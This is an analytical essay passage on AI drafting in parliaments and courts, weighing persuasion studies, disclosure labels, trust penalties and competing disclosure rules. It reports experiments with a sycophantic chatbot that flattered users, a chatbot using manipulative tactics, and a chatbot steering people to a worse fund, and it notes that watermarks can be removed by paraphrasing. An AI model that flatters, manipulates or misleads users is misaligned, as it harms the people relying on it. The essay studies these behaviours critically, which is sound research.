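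The example is exaggerated, because members who read for themselves may share a mistake from the official briefing, and members who use a chatbot ask it different questions. Party lines also made speeches alike long before AI. A member can ask a chatbot for the best objections to her own party's bill, but one who wants a speech ready in four minutes probably won't.

The number of claims harms deliberation in a different way, because answering a claim usually takes longer than making it. The restricted AI in the persuasion experiments made about 12 checkable claims in some 350 words, so a 400-word speech at that rate would contain 13 or 14. If an opponent needs half a minute to correct each misleading claim, a three-minute reply can correct only six. The rest go unanswered, and the experiments suggest that listeners won't know which of them are false. The imbalance is worse outside the chamber.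 The European Parliament's lawyers spent two days refuting one piece of AI legal advice.

Labels on AI-written text would not stop somebody from overwhelming an opponent with claims, just as they would not stop bulk amendments, but a duty to produce sources might. Disclosure that names the tool is more useful against uniformity, because a committee whose members find that they all relied on one summary can ask somebody to read the clause itself.

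### Who gains a voice

AI can also improve deliberation by letting more people take part, which was the first of Habermas's conditions. On 13 October 2026 Baroness Campbell, a disabled member of the House of Lords, gave a speech on the government's health bill in an artificial copy of her voice. Disability News Service's *Disabled peer uses AI tech to recreate the voice* (2026) reports that software from the company ElevenLabs built the copy from recordings made before 2012, when she began using a ventilator full-time. Since then she had read part of each speech herself and an assistant had read the rest. Reading exhausted her, and some colleagues could not follow what she said. The Lords' procedure committee allowed the recording as a reasonable adjustment under equality law. Ten days after the speech, PoliticsHome's *AI has given me back my voice* (2026) described the technology as potentially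 transformative for parliamentary democracy.

Nothing in the account suggests that AI wrote the speech, which drew on Campbell's own experience of paying for care with a personal health budget. AI openly delivered words that, as far as is known, a human wrote, which is the reverse of Bill Oliver's case. Campbell has to prepare her words in advance, and a recording cannot answer an intervention, but the House hears more from her than it did before.

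A councillor with dyslexia, a witness who thinks in Somali or a tenant who left school at fifteen may have a better argument than the person opposing them but need help putting it into words. Money matters too. According to Slaw's *The Case for and Against Co-Authoring With AI* (2026), lawyers who take pride in good prose may think an AI-written letter shows a lack of care, but in a busy legal aid practice the alternative may be no letter at all. A judge who would have preferred the lawyer's own prose still learns more from an AI-drafted letter than from none.

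Hackenburg and colleagues raise the same hope for small charities and grassroots campaigners, who could argue on more equal terms with richer opponents. They also consider that governments, parties and large companies might get the best systems first and pull further ahead. Cheap chatbots can now write a competent draft for a poorly funded speaker, so the hope seems more realistic for a planning committee than for a national election, where the richer side can also pay to reach more people.

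The access argument justifies limiting disclosure rules but not dropping them. Requiring every AI user to declare it publicly could force a member to reveal a disability she would rather keep private, and would give others another reason to dismiss people who already struggle to be taken seriously. The member could tell the clerks instead, much as Campbell went to a committee.

### The objection that origin is irrelevant

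The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. An argument about compensation for owners is equally valid or invalid whether a chatbot or a person wrote it. Someone who cares only about reasons may therefore conclude that the audience has no use for disclosure.

The objection is right about arguments that listeners can fully check for themselves. A member who follows the reasoning on compensation and finds no fault in it, but votes against it because a chatbot wrote it, makes the mistake of judging an argument by its author. So does a judge who gives less weight to a sound submission because it is labelled as AI-written. The objection is therefore a strong case against banning or discounting AI text on grounds of quality.

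Listeners can't check much of a speech for themselves. When a member describes a tenant's letter, the House has only her word for it, and asking how she knows is not a fallacy. Neither is checking AI-written text first, if chatbots get citations wrong more often than lawyers do. As models improve, that reason for disclosure may disappear, and lawyers' citations might even become the ones to check first.

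Whether AI wrote a text is also evidence about the person presenting it. James Mixon, managing attorney at a California court, argues in *The brief on my desk is good* (2026) that a lawyer's prose used to demonstrate skill because nobody could produce it without doing the thinking, and that AI has broken that link. It was once sensible for judges to trust a well-made brief a little more, but that no longer works. Disclosure restores some of the lost information, though a few questions at the hearing would restore more. Likewise, if thirty members give the same reason for opposing a bill, a colleague may take it as a sign that thirty people looked at the matter and agreed. If one chatbot gave it to all of them, the reason is just as good, but she should count it as coming from one source.

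## How disclosure affects listeners and speakers

Supporters of disclosure often assume that a label will make audiences more careful about AI-written text, while opponents often assume it will make them unfair to the speaker. In the experiments so far, labels have hardly changed how much listeners believe a message. But people who admit using AI do lose trust, and fear of this stops many others from disclosing their use.

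### Belief in the message

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether disclosure affects belief. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a short message in favour of it, and rated their support again. Few people hold firm views on the four policies used, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote every message, but the researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing.

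The messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on average. Messages with the AI label were 0.11 points more persuasive than messages with no label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error was nearly two points either way, so the label could at worst have removed about 1.7 points, less than a fifth of the effect. The label also had no measurable effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

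Gallegos and colleagues think "no label" is the right comparison because most proposed rules would leave human texts unlabelled. In a parliament, though, listeners normally assume that the speaker or her staff wrote the speech, so the human label may be the closer match. Messages labelled as AI-written were 1.04 points less persuasive than messages labelled as human-written, a difference that could be due to chance. Among participants who believed the label, the gap was 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. Among older participants it was 3.13 points, which was significant. A label might therefore reduce a speech's persuasive effect by a tenth or a fifth, and by more with an older audience, but most of the effect would remain.

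The researchers corrected factual errors in the messages before showing them to anyone, so participants who ignored the label were not misled by such errors. This limits what the result means for deliberation, because the experiment cannot show whether a label helps listeners catch an invented statistic, which is the main protection that supporters of labels hope for.

Other research seems to contradict this finding, mostly because it measured something different. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive under an AI label than under a human one, especially when the supposed human was an expert. In another, people liked vaccine messages by GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, less if they thought an AI had written them. Those participants gave their opinion of a message, whereas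 Gallegos and colleagues measured whether a message had changed participants' opinion of the policy, which can happen even when people think the argument is weak.

Stronger warnings do not necessarily work better. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on a chatbot that flattered its users. A plain statement that the chatbot was an AI had no measurable effect on users' views of it, perhaps because they already knew. Warnings that it was sycophantic lowered users' moral trust in it by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, but hardly reduced its influence on them. With a difference that size, a randomly chosen unwarned user would trust the chatbot more than a randomly chosen warned user about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if the warnings had no effect.

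Disclosing the speaker's interest may not help either. In an experiment reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that recommended the better fund raised the share who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that recommended the worse fund cut that share by almost 30 points. The chatbot was just as influential when participants learned that a bank provided it and had an interest in their choice. About 3,700 people took part, according to the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026). This casts some doubt on older rules that require people to disclose hidden interests, such as the one on friend-of-the-court briefs. However, judges have far more practice than amateur investors at reading text from people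 with an interest in the outcome.

Disclosure did reduce a chatbot's influence on beliefs in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tested an interface that pointed out the chatbot's manipulative tactics to its users. Their beliefs shifted significantly less than those of a control group. They also rated the chatbot's good intentions at 3.51, against 5.02 in the control group, a gap of 0.84 standard deviations. This result probably differs from the other experiments because these users learned what was wrong with the particular text in front of them. A label on a speech doesn't tell listeners that, but an opponent who points out that the speech's figure for empty homes has no source comes much closer.

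### Trust in the person

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, on how people judge someone who admits using AI. Trust fell in all 13, according to Ober (2025), *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had helped with the grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

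Trust still fell when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the result. When a court certificate combines a disclosure with a promise of human review, the promise may therefore not protect the filer's reputation. The professors' own summary, EGADE's *I Use AI at Work*, adds that legal analysts and hiring managers reacted as the general public did, and that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. People who liked technology or thought AI was accurate penalised disclosure less, but those who merely used AI often penalised it as much as non-users did.

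Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), examined why disclosing AI use lowers trust. They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half saw that ChatGPT had drafted it, while the others saw only a loading symbol. The average trust score for the director was 2.38 among those who knew about ChatGPT and 2.81 in the other group, making it 15%, or 0.46 standard deviations, lower with disclosure. With so few participants, the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large, but a second experiment produced the same pattern.

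Participants who saw the disclosure also found the director's way of working less typical, and thought him less committed to the job and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann argue that people first notice something unusual and then judge more harshly because of it, though they did not test whether the judgments form in that order. If they are right, the loss should shrink as AI drafting becomes ordinary, as it may already have done for human speechwriting.

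People judge authenticity by what they know about who wrote a text, not by how it reads. In a study described by PsyPost, participants found AI-generated versions of politicians' debate answers more authentic than the real answers. A member of parliament could therefore seem more sincere than usual when reading out a chatbot's speech, then less sincere than usual once she said she had used a chatbot.

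Disclosure may lower readers' opinion of the author even when it doesn't lower their opinion of the text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Rae in which a label didn't change trust in the quality of the writing, but made the writer seem less qualified and less hard-working. This fits the results on belief. A member who discloses might win the argument about compensation for owners but lose some of her constituents' respect.

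These experiments compare people who disclose AI use with people who say nothing, and participants who hear nothing probably assume that a person did the work. The whole loss of trust should therefore not be treated as an injustice to honest people. A manager who uses ChatGPT to dismiss people without saying so keeps trust that he would lose if his staff knew. Whether that is unfair to the manager who admits it depends on whether the staff are right to mind.

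Schilke told Ober that trust drops further if a third party reveals the AI use than if the speaker admits it, and called exposure, for instance by someone running a detector, "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned". Ober gives no figure for the extra loss, which a speaker would need when deciding whether to disclose. The courts in *Fletcher* and *Lnu* also treated concealment as worse than candour.

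Disclosure does not always reduce trust. In a study of research abstracts described in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, readers who saw no statement about AI speculated about where the text had come from, while a statement settled the question and made the text seem more trustworthy. Readers rated human-written abstracts edited by AI highest for clarity, and fully AI-written ones lowest for quality and trust. Perhaps it helped that they were judging a text and had no particular person to blame. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports that disclosure has had both positive and negative effects in advertising, although most studies of news have found negative ones.

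Saying nothing about authorship may also harm speakers more as AI text spreads. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research suggesting that people penalise AI-written text mainly when they believe that some of the texts they see come from AI and some do not. Parliaments are now such a setting. In the Welsh parliament, the presiding officer has been guessing which speeches came from a chatbot, so even a member who writes every word herself may be suspected of using one.

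There seems to be no published experiment in which a politician tells voters that AI drafted a speech. Most existing disclosure experiments concern strangers in a single encounter, as Schilke and Reimann acknowledge. Voters may know an MP's record over many years, which could reduce the loss of trust, but they may also hold representatives to a higher standard than graphic designers.

### What voters say about politicians and AI

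Surveys suggest a higher standard, although few cover speeches. In *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) analysed answers collected in November 2024 from 990 people in the United Kingdom and 2,117 in Japan. Respondents rated their support for two uses of AI in politics from 1 ("Do not support at all") to 5 ("Support completely").

| Use of AI | UK average | Japan average |
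|---|---|---|
| Helping members of parliament to make better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots deciding in place of politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Almost half of the British respondents gave the lowest possible rating to AI that only helps with decisions, and nearly four in five gave it to AI that makes them. Davey cites a British poll in which almost half of respondents opposed MPs using AI "in any capacity". This appears to be the same survey. If so, "in any capacity" is broader than the survey question, since people who reject AI help with decisions may not mind an MP using it to correct spelling. The survey also did not ask about drafting or disclosure.

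In both countries, people who thought AI beneficial were more supportive, and people who said it scared them were less so. British graduates were more open than others to AI that helps MPs and less open to AI that replaces them. Britons on the right were more supportive of both, but the two ends of the political scale differed by only about half a point on AI that helps MPs. According to the paper's discussion, support in Japan was higher on the left, but its own analysis found no significant relationship.

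Voters are less hostile to AI elsewhere in government. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Support for AI in Public Administration*, report that people in both countries were relatively open to its use in routine administration. In polling by The Economist, people drew a similar distinction between politicians and others who write with AI. Voters seem to object less to the technology than to its use by someone they elected to think on their behalf.

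Swedish evidence is harder to apply. As Suvanto and colleagues summarise it, the 2026 report by the SOM Institute, a survey organisation at the University of Gothenburg, shows that Swedes worry about AI-generated misinformation influencing elections, but someone with that worry may have no view on a member who drafts a motion with a chatbot. None of these surveys measures how many votes a politician would lose by disclosing AI use, and the British and Japanese answers are two years old.

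### Why speakers stay silent

People's explanations for keeping quiet match the experiments. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) reports that the respondents most willing to disclose did not want to take credit for work that was not theirs. One of the least willing "would probably be ashamed to admit using the tools". Another was proud of the work but careful about mentioning AI because of the stigma. Some would tell colleagues but not clients. Other possible reasons for silence, according to a survey of 777 researchers cited in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, include a belief that the use was appropriate and a sense that everybody now does it.

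Schilke and Reimann describe the resulting choice in a University of Arizona article: be open and risk a backlash, or say nothing and risk a worse one later. A small model makes the choice clearer. Let *D* be the trust that a speaker loses for certain by disclosing, *E* the trust she loses if somebody exposes her, and *p* the chance of exposure. If she cares only about trust, she will disclose when

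*D* < *p* × *E*

or, put differently, when *p* is greater than *D*/*E*. Suppose that disclosing costs 5 points of trust and exposure costs 20. These numbers, like all the others in the model, are only illustrative. She will then disclose only if the chance of exposure is above 5/20, or one in four.

A single AI-drafted speech rarely carries that much risk, but a career of them might. Suppose that each one has a 2% chance of exposure. After 15 such speeches, the chance of at least one exposure is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or 26%. A member who would lose 5 points only once by admitting her use of AI should therefore admit it if she expects to give at least 15 such speeches. If she would lose 5 points at every admission, she still does better to stay silent. She might therefore be more willing to post a general statement on her website about how her office uses AI than to label every speech.

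The gap between *D* and *E* matters as much as the chance of exposure. If exposure loses her only 7 points, she will stay silent unless that chance is above 71%. Exposure has not always ruined politicians, and Bill Oliver seems to have faced no formal penalty. But the chance of exposure is rising. The Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list's *Ovo su političari kojima umjetna inteligencija piše govore* (2026), a translation of The Economist's report on AI in speeches, names the MP who topped the list in the magazine's analysis.

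| Situation | Cost of disclosing | Cost of exposure | Chance of exposure above which disclosing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is voluntary | 5 | 20 | 25% |
| Exposure is only slightly worse than admission | 5 | 7 | 71% |
| A rule adds a penalty of 30 for hiding AI use | 5 | 50 | 10% |
| The same rule, after AI drafting has become ordinary | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Listeners know that half of all accusations are false | 5 | 10 | 50% |
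| Hardly anyone cares about AI drafting any more | 0.5 | 2 | 25% |

A mandatory disclosure rule can make hiding AI use riskier. It may also make admitting it less damaging, because a label that half the chamber carries no longer singles anyone out, but this second effect depends on people obeying the rule. Suppose that 100 members use AI, that 20 of them disclose it and lose 5 points each, and that the other 80 face a 5% chance of losing 20 points, with no further penalty. Those 80 lose an average of 1 point each, a fifth of what the honest members lose. Schilke and Reimann warn of this outcome and conclude that a mandate needs robust enforcement.

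EGADE suggests using AI detectors for that purpose. That may work in a company, but a legislature that relied on detectors would also put members who have nothing to disclose at risk.

**When detectors flag honest speakers.** If a detector wrongly flags 2% of human-written speeches and somebody publishes the results, a member who writes 15 speeches herself has a 26% chance of being accused at least once, the same as the AI user above, assuming the errors are independent. The better commercial detectors make far fewer mistakes. But Suvanto and colleagues cite researchers who suspect that detectors wrongly flag second-language and neurodivergent writers more often, so the risk may fall mainly on a few members, who cannot avoid it by being more open.

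False accusations also help people who do hide their use of AI. Once listeners know that many accusations are wrong, an exposed AI user can blame the detection software, and some will believe her. If half of all accusations were false and listeners discounted them accordingly, she would lose 10 points from exposure instead of 20, and would disclose only if the chance of exposure was above 50%. Unreliable detection therefore harms the innocent and also weakens the incentive to disclose.

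If nearly every speech carries a label, admitting AI use will do members almost no harm, but neither will being found out. In the last row of the table, both harms have fallen to a tenth of their original size and the threshold is still 25%. Members would no longer have much reason to hide AI use, but they would have no more reason than before to mention it. A rule could still produce labels, because members would lose face for breaking it even if nobody minded the AI. Listeners would learn very little from the labels, since a label on nine speeches in ten does not help them decide which to check.

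### What disclosure can still do

If a label barely changes what people believe, it is a poor defence against persuasive AI text. Gallegos and colleagues reach the same conclusion and think that persuasion should not be the main reason for labelling. They still expect labels to improve transparency, and their data support this. Among participants who saw no label, 39% thought that a human had written the AI-generated message, 31% thought that an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Among those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it.

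Disclosure may also prompt people to check. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment with 40 news readers, people checked sources more often when an article disclosed AI use, whether in one line or in detail. Trust fell only with the detailed version. This is compatible with the finding that labels do not change belief, because a reader who checks an accurate article has no reason to change her mind. Forty readers are too few to support a general rule, but if the result holds up, a short label would bring some of this extra scrutiny to a parliament or a court with little loss of trust in the speaker. However, the focus groups mentioned in *Uneven Use* wanted more than a bare label when AI had done substantial work.

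A record of AI use is useful even if no listener looks at it. Researchers now have to infer AI use from wording, since no one in the Westminster and Swedish study disclosed any. Disclosure would give them more reliable evidence, provided that members told the truth. It would also make mistakes easier to correct. If a widely used model was found to have misread a clause of the housing bill, clerks could find the speeches and amendments that relied on it and ask the members responsible to check them. For that purpose, clerks could keep the record without showing it to voters, so members would lose less by being honest.

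The remaining reason for disclosure is respect for the audience. A constituent who writes to her MP about her benefits may want to know whether a person read her letter, even if the reply is correct and knowing would not change what she does next. The trust that people lose by disclosing is a better argument for asking them to disclose than against it, though it is sometimes used against it. If an audience would think less of a speaker for using AI, then not telling them withholds something they care about. This does not hold when the audience's reaction is mere prejudice, as it might be towards a speaker who uses AI because of a disability.

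## Comparing possible disclosure rules on the same cases

A judge who wants real citations, a clerk who wants to trace a misread clause and a constituent who wants to know whether a person read her letter would each write a different AI disclosure rule. All three would have to decide which uses of AI must be disclosed, by whom, to whom and in what form, who checks, and what happens to people who break the rule.

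### Choices that every rule involves

The most argument is over what should trigger disclosure. New York's Assembly Bill 8546 defines generative AI so broadly that it includes any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". Paykin (2026), in *Is This AI Rule Necessary?*, an article for the New York State Bar Association, points out that this covers Google Translate, the software that turns a faxed exhibit into searchable text, and the calendar on a lawyer's phone. A 2023 order by Judge Michael Baylson of Pennsylvania was just as broad, requiring filers to disclose AI use "in any way".

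A rule can instead depend on what the AI contributed, as in Canada's Federal Court, which exempts tools that only suggest changes. Requiring disclosure even for a spelling check would put a label on nearly every text, while requiring it only for a chatbot's speech read out unseen would exempt a member who changed one sentence of the draft. Any rule between these two requires people to judge how much of the wording is their own, and most will judge in their own favour.

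The simplest rule requires whoever delivers a text to disclose, but a minister cannot disclose AI use that her officials never told her about. The disclosure can go to the whole audience or only to the body's officers. Telling only the officers does less damage to trust in the speaker, but listeners do not learn that AI was used. The form and content of a disclosure should depend on its purpose. Judge Stephen Vaden of the US Court of International Trade wanted to protect confidential business information, so his 2023 order requires filers to name the program, identify the passages it drafted and certify that no confidential information reached anyone unauthorised. A court worried only about fake cases would not need these requirements.

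Compliance is difficult to check under any disclosure rule. Mortimer (2026), in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*, reports that the British government rejected such a ban because there is no failsafe way to tell when AI made something. There is no failsafe way to tell with text either, unless the speaker reads out the chatbot's notes to its user. It is much easier to check whether a cited case exists, or whether a speaker can explain her figures.

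The penalty also affects who obeys. Paykin notes that the New York bill names no enforcer, sets no civil penalty and allows no time to correct mistakes. A lawyer who swears a false affidavit risks a perjury charge, but one who files no affidavit does not. Judge Brantley Starr's 2023 order in Texas avoided this problem by striking out filings from anyone who had not submitted a certificate.

### Six designs

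**No new rule.** People remain responsible for whatever they sign or say. Grossman, Grimm and Brown (2023) give the fullest defence of this position for courts in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*. Grossman and Brown are computer science professors, and Grimm is a retired federal judge. They argue that a signature under Rule 11 already certifies a reasonable inquiry, that a similar rule covers evidence exchanged before trial, and that lawyers' professional rules require competence, honesty to the court and confidentiality. They find it hard to imagine what one judge's order would add if the penalties for breaking these rules do not deter a lawyer.

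They also see problems with the orders. Some were so vague that a lawyer could not tell whether to report using Grammarly, a writing assistant. Requirements differed between judges, so honest filers could break them by mistake, and detailed disclosure could reveal a lawyer's strategy. The orders might also discourage people from using tools that make litigation cheaper. Grossman and her co-authors would prefer public notices about the risks, or court-wide rules adopted after public comment.

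Their case is strong on fake citations. Paykin describes a later example from New York, where in January 2026 an appeals court punished a lawyer and a litigant over 23 fabricated cases without any AI rule. But the redundancy argument works only if disclosure is meant solely to prevent false content. A judge can't learn from a Rule 11 signature whether a chatbot summarised the evidence. The argument is also weaker in a legislature, where members sign no such certificate.

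The article makes one surprising exception, finding no problem with requiring self-represented litigants to disclose AI help. Rule 11 binds those litigants too, and better access to justice for them is one of the article's reasons for opposing the orders. The article compares the requirement to local ethics rules under which a lawyer's hidden help must be disclosed, although the American Bar Association had rejected that approach in 2007. A better defence would be that a litigant without a lawyer has no professional regulator, so the judge has less to rely on.

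Under a **verification-only** rule, whoever delivers the text must check its facts and citations but need not mention AI. New York's state courts adopted this rule for lawyers, and Paykin prefers it to the bill partly because the courts can amend it faster than legislators can amend a statute.

Under **disclosure on request**, nobody has to volunteer anything, but everybody must answer truthfully if a judge, chair or official asks. Singapore's courts work roughly this way, and members of parliament can already put such questions to ministers. In April 2026 the Wales Office (2026), a British government department, was asked whether it had used AI to draft legislation or policy, and it answered that AI was "most commonly used for research and to check, critique, and otherwise interrogate drafts". The answer describes the department's habits but doesn't identify any particular policy, so nobody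 could use it to recheck one.

Requests produce even less disclosure when there is no penalty for an evasive answer. The Journal asked members of the Dáil, the 174-member lower house of the Irish parliament, whether they used AI in their work, and just four said yes. Some probably did not reply, but it is hard to believe that only four use it.

**A label on each text.** Whenever AI was involved, the speaker or filer says so. The declarations that Hannah Blythyn wanted in the Senedd could take this form. Ralph Artigliere, a retired American judge, questioned rules of this kind for lawyers in EDRM's *Are We Choking the Golden Goose?*, which warns of "undue stigma on valuable tools for justice". The experiments on trust partly support him. Paykin writes that about 16% of federal trial judges had issued some kind of AI order by February 2024, and that most of them have since withdrawn their orders,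 narrowed them or let them lapse. Judge Wang's order for Colorado came later, however, so not all judges are moving away from such orders.

**A published statement for each office.** Allen proposes that the Senedd require every member to state how their office uses AI. A member could say that the office doesn't use it at all, uses it for research but not speechwriting, uses it as an editor, or uses it "everywhere and for everything". The Senedd would publish the statements beside the Register of Interests, where members declare property and outside work, and members would update them every few months.

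Allen mainly objects to pretence. He mentions an MP in The Economist's report who denied using AI after a detector flagged his speeches, but said that he and his assistant joked about how often his style resembled a chatbot's. A member can say that to a reporter at no risk, but would find it harder to enter a false category in an official register, because doing so would break a definite rule.

Such statements would also make detectors more useful. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written speeches, and a member who says she writes her own gives 40 a year. If she is honest, the chance of three or more flags in a year is about 0.75%, assuming that the errors are independent. The Senedd has 96 members, so at that rate, even if all of them were honest, this would happen to about two members every three years on average. Three flags would therefore be a poor basis for an accusation,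 but ten would be very unlikely to occur by chance unless the detector kept misreading the same member's style.

The categories are still broad. "Used as an editor" could mean a spelling check or a chatbot that rewrote every sentence, and listeners would not know which speeches the category applied to.

**A ban for certain texts** would require a person to write them. Courts in New South Wales apply this rule to witness statements, and the Civil Justice Council's working group recommended something similar for trial witnesses in England. A draft policy by the Irish MEP Barry Andrews restricts AI in parliamentary speeches, decisions on how to vote, press release quotes, opinion pieces, parliamentary questions and letters to constituents. But The Irish Times reports that the same policy lets AI "assist" in drafting parliamentary questions and correspondence. An MEP who asks AI for a draft and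 changes a few lines could claim that it assisted, so the ban would depend on each MEP's own judgment of what counts as assistance.

### Five cases

The comparison uses five cases. A backbencher, meaning a member with no government or party office, reads out a speech on the empty-homes bill that a chatbot wrote, without having looked at it first. A minister gives a speech that officials wrote from background notes condensed by AI. A tenant without a lawyer files an accurate defence to an eviction claim, drafted by a chatbot. A member with a condition that makes writing exhausting dictates her points and has AI turn them into a speech. A campaign sends a regulator 10,000 AI-written comments under the names of real residents, of whom 9,000 clicked a button to agree and 1,000 have never heard of the campaign.

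| Design | Backbencher | Minister | Tenant | Disabled member | Campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | Answers for the speech if somebody challenges it | Answers for the speech; the AI notes stay unknown | Signs and files as usual | Speaks as usual | Residents answer in theory, but nobody asks them |
| Verification only | Must check the facts, so must at least read the speech | Officials must check the notes against the originals | Complies already | Checks her facts like anyone else | One check covers every comment; the false names remain |
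| Disclosure on request | Must admit it if a colleague asks | Must find out from officials, then answer | Explains at the hearing if the judge asks | May have to explain herself in public | An official can question a sample of residents |
| Label on each text | Must announce it | Depends on whether research triggers the label | Must label an accurate defence; may meet suspicion | Must label every speech | 10,000 labels if the campaign obeys |
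| Office statement | Voters learn the habit, but listeners may not know about this speech | A department could describe its general practice | Does not apply | One general entry, with no reason given | Does not apply unless campaigns must register |
| Ban for certain texts | Breaks the rule if it covers speeches | Allowed if it covers only drafting | Allowed for the defence, but not for her evidence | Needs an exemption | Breaks the rule if it covers comments, but detection is unlikely |

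A verification duty would improve the backbencher's conduct most directly, because she would have to read the speech to check it. But nobody would know whether she had checked it until a false figure came to light. Disclosure on request depends on a colleague becoming suspicious, and the backbencher could truthfully reply that her office had prepared the speech. A label would tell the House at once that AI had been used, but it would not distinguish her from a colleague who had spent an hour rewriting an AI draft and could defend every line.

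A ban directly addresses her case but can also catch harmless uses. The Canadian Press reports that the Conservative MP Scott Reid consulted AI during question period to find out which standing order a heckler was breaking. A ban on AI in the chamber would prohibit this, but a ban on AI-written speeches would allow it.

In the minister's case, by contrast, a person wrote the speech, but AI shaped what that person knew. A rule that requires a label only when AI drafts the text would not cover this speech, while a rule that requires one for any AI use would put a label on nearly every government speech. To confirm that a four-page summary is fair, an official has to read the 200 pages behind it, which uses up the time the AI saved. Most departments would probably check only the figures the minister planned to quote. A department-wide statement is more realistic, since the department may know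 that its officials summarise with AI even when nobody can say who did so for a particular speech.

The tenant gains nothing from most of the rules, and a labelling rule could hurt her. A court may strike out an accurate defence if it has no label, or give it less weight if it does. The English approach for lawyers, in which a named professional takes responsibility, is not available to her, so the court has only her own signature. A ban would affect her evidence, because she could not have a chatbot rephrase her account of the damp in her flat. The court would hear it in her own words, however awkward.

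If she speaks little English, she may also need a translation. The Civil Justice Council suggested in its interim report that parties might use public machine translation for witness statements, provided they name the tool. Naming it is useful here because the other side could run the original through the same tool and compare the results.

If a parliament banned AI-written speeches but exempted members with a medical reason, everyone who heard the disabled member read one would know that she had such a reason. Exemptions may also be too narrow. The Civil Justice Council's proposals exempt accessibility software, but only where it does not generate substantive content. That would probably cover a program that reads text aloud, but not a chatbot that writes sentences from her notes.

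The House of Lords gave Baroness Campbell individual permission to play recorded speeches, and a parliament could give similar permission for drafting with AI. Her adjustment was visible anyway, because she was already the only peer allowed to bring an assistant into the chamber, according to Disability News Service. A member with an invisible condition could lose more privacy. An office statement would suit such a member better than a label, because many colleagues would choose the same category for reasons unrelated to disability.

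In the campaign case, the false names matter more than the use of AI. A labelling rule would rely on the honesty of a campaign that has borrowed 1,000 names, and a ban would mostly stop honest residents from using chatbots. Grossman, Grimm and Brown similarly pointed out that anyone can remove a watermark, a hidden mark showing that AI produced a text, by having a model that doesn't add watermarks paraphrase the text.

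Asking residents works better, and a regulator needs to ask only a few. If 10% had never agreed and officials wrote to 30 residents chosen at random, the chance of reaching at least one who had never agreed would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, provided that all 30 replied. Finding one would not show which of the other comments were false, but it would justify checking them all before counting any.

### Purposes and costs

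Requiring verification improves accuracy the most. It takes time, but adds little work for people who already check their work. A label leaves the checking to the audience, and a regulator with 10,000 labelled comments would not know which to check first.

Disclosure on request is the most useful rule for accountability, so long as the questions go beyond whether AI was involved. A judge learns more by asking the tenant when she paid her rent than by asking whether she used a chatbot. Such questions take up hearing or debating time. Requiring a signature without questions takes almost no time but establishes only whom to blame.

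Comparing people fairly may require a ban on AI, as in speech contests, or disclosure by everyone involved. The Civil Justice Council applied this idea to expert witnesses, because an expert's undisclosed use of AI could undermine the "level playing field" with the other side's expert. Unless cheating can be detected, a ban penalises the people who obey it.

People who want to know what influenced a speech or a decision need the name of the system and what it did. A detailed label on a text gives both, but it exposes the speaker every time. Office statements could show that forty offices rely on the same model, but Allen's categories would have to include the product's name. The Wales Office mentioned only "a range of tools". Even if a backbencher's office listed every tool it used, that wouldn't cover a speech that came from the party's headquarters, unless the party published a statement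 as well.
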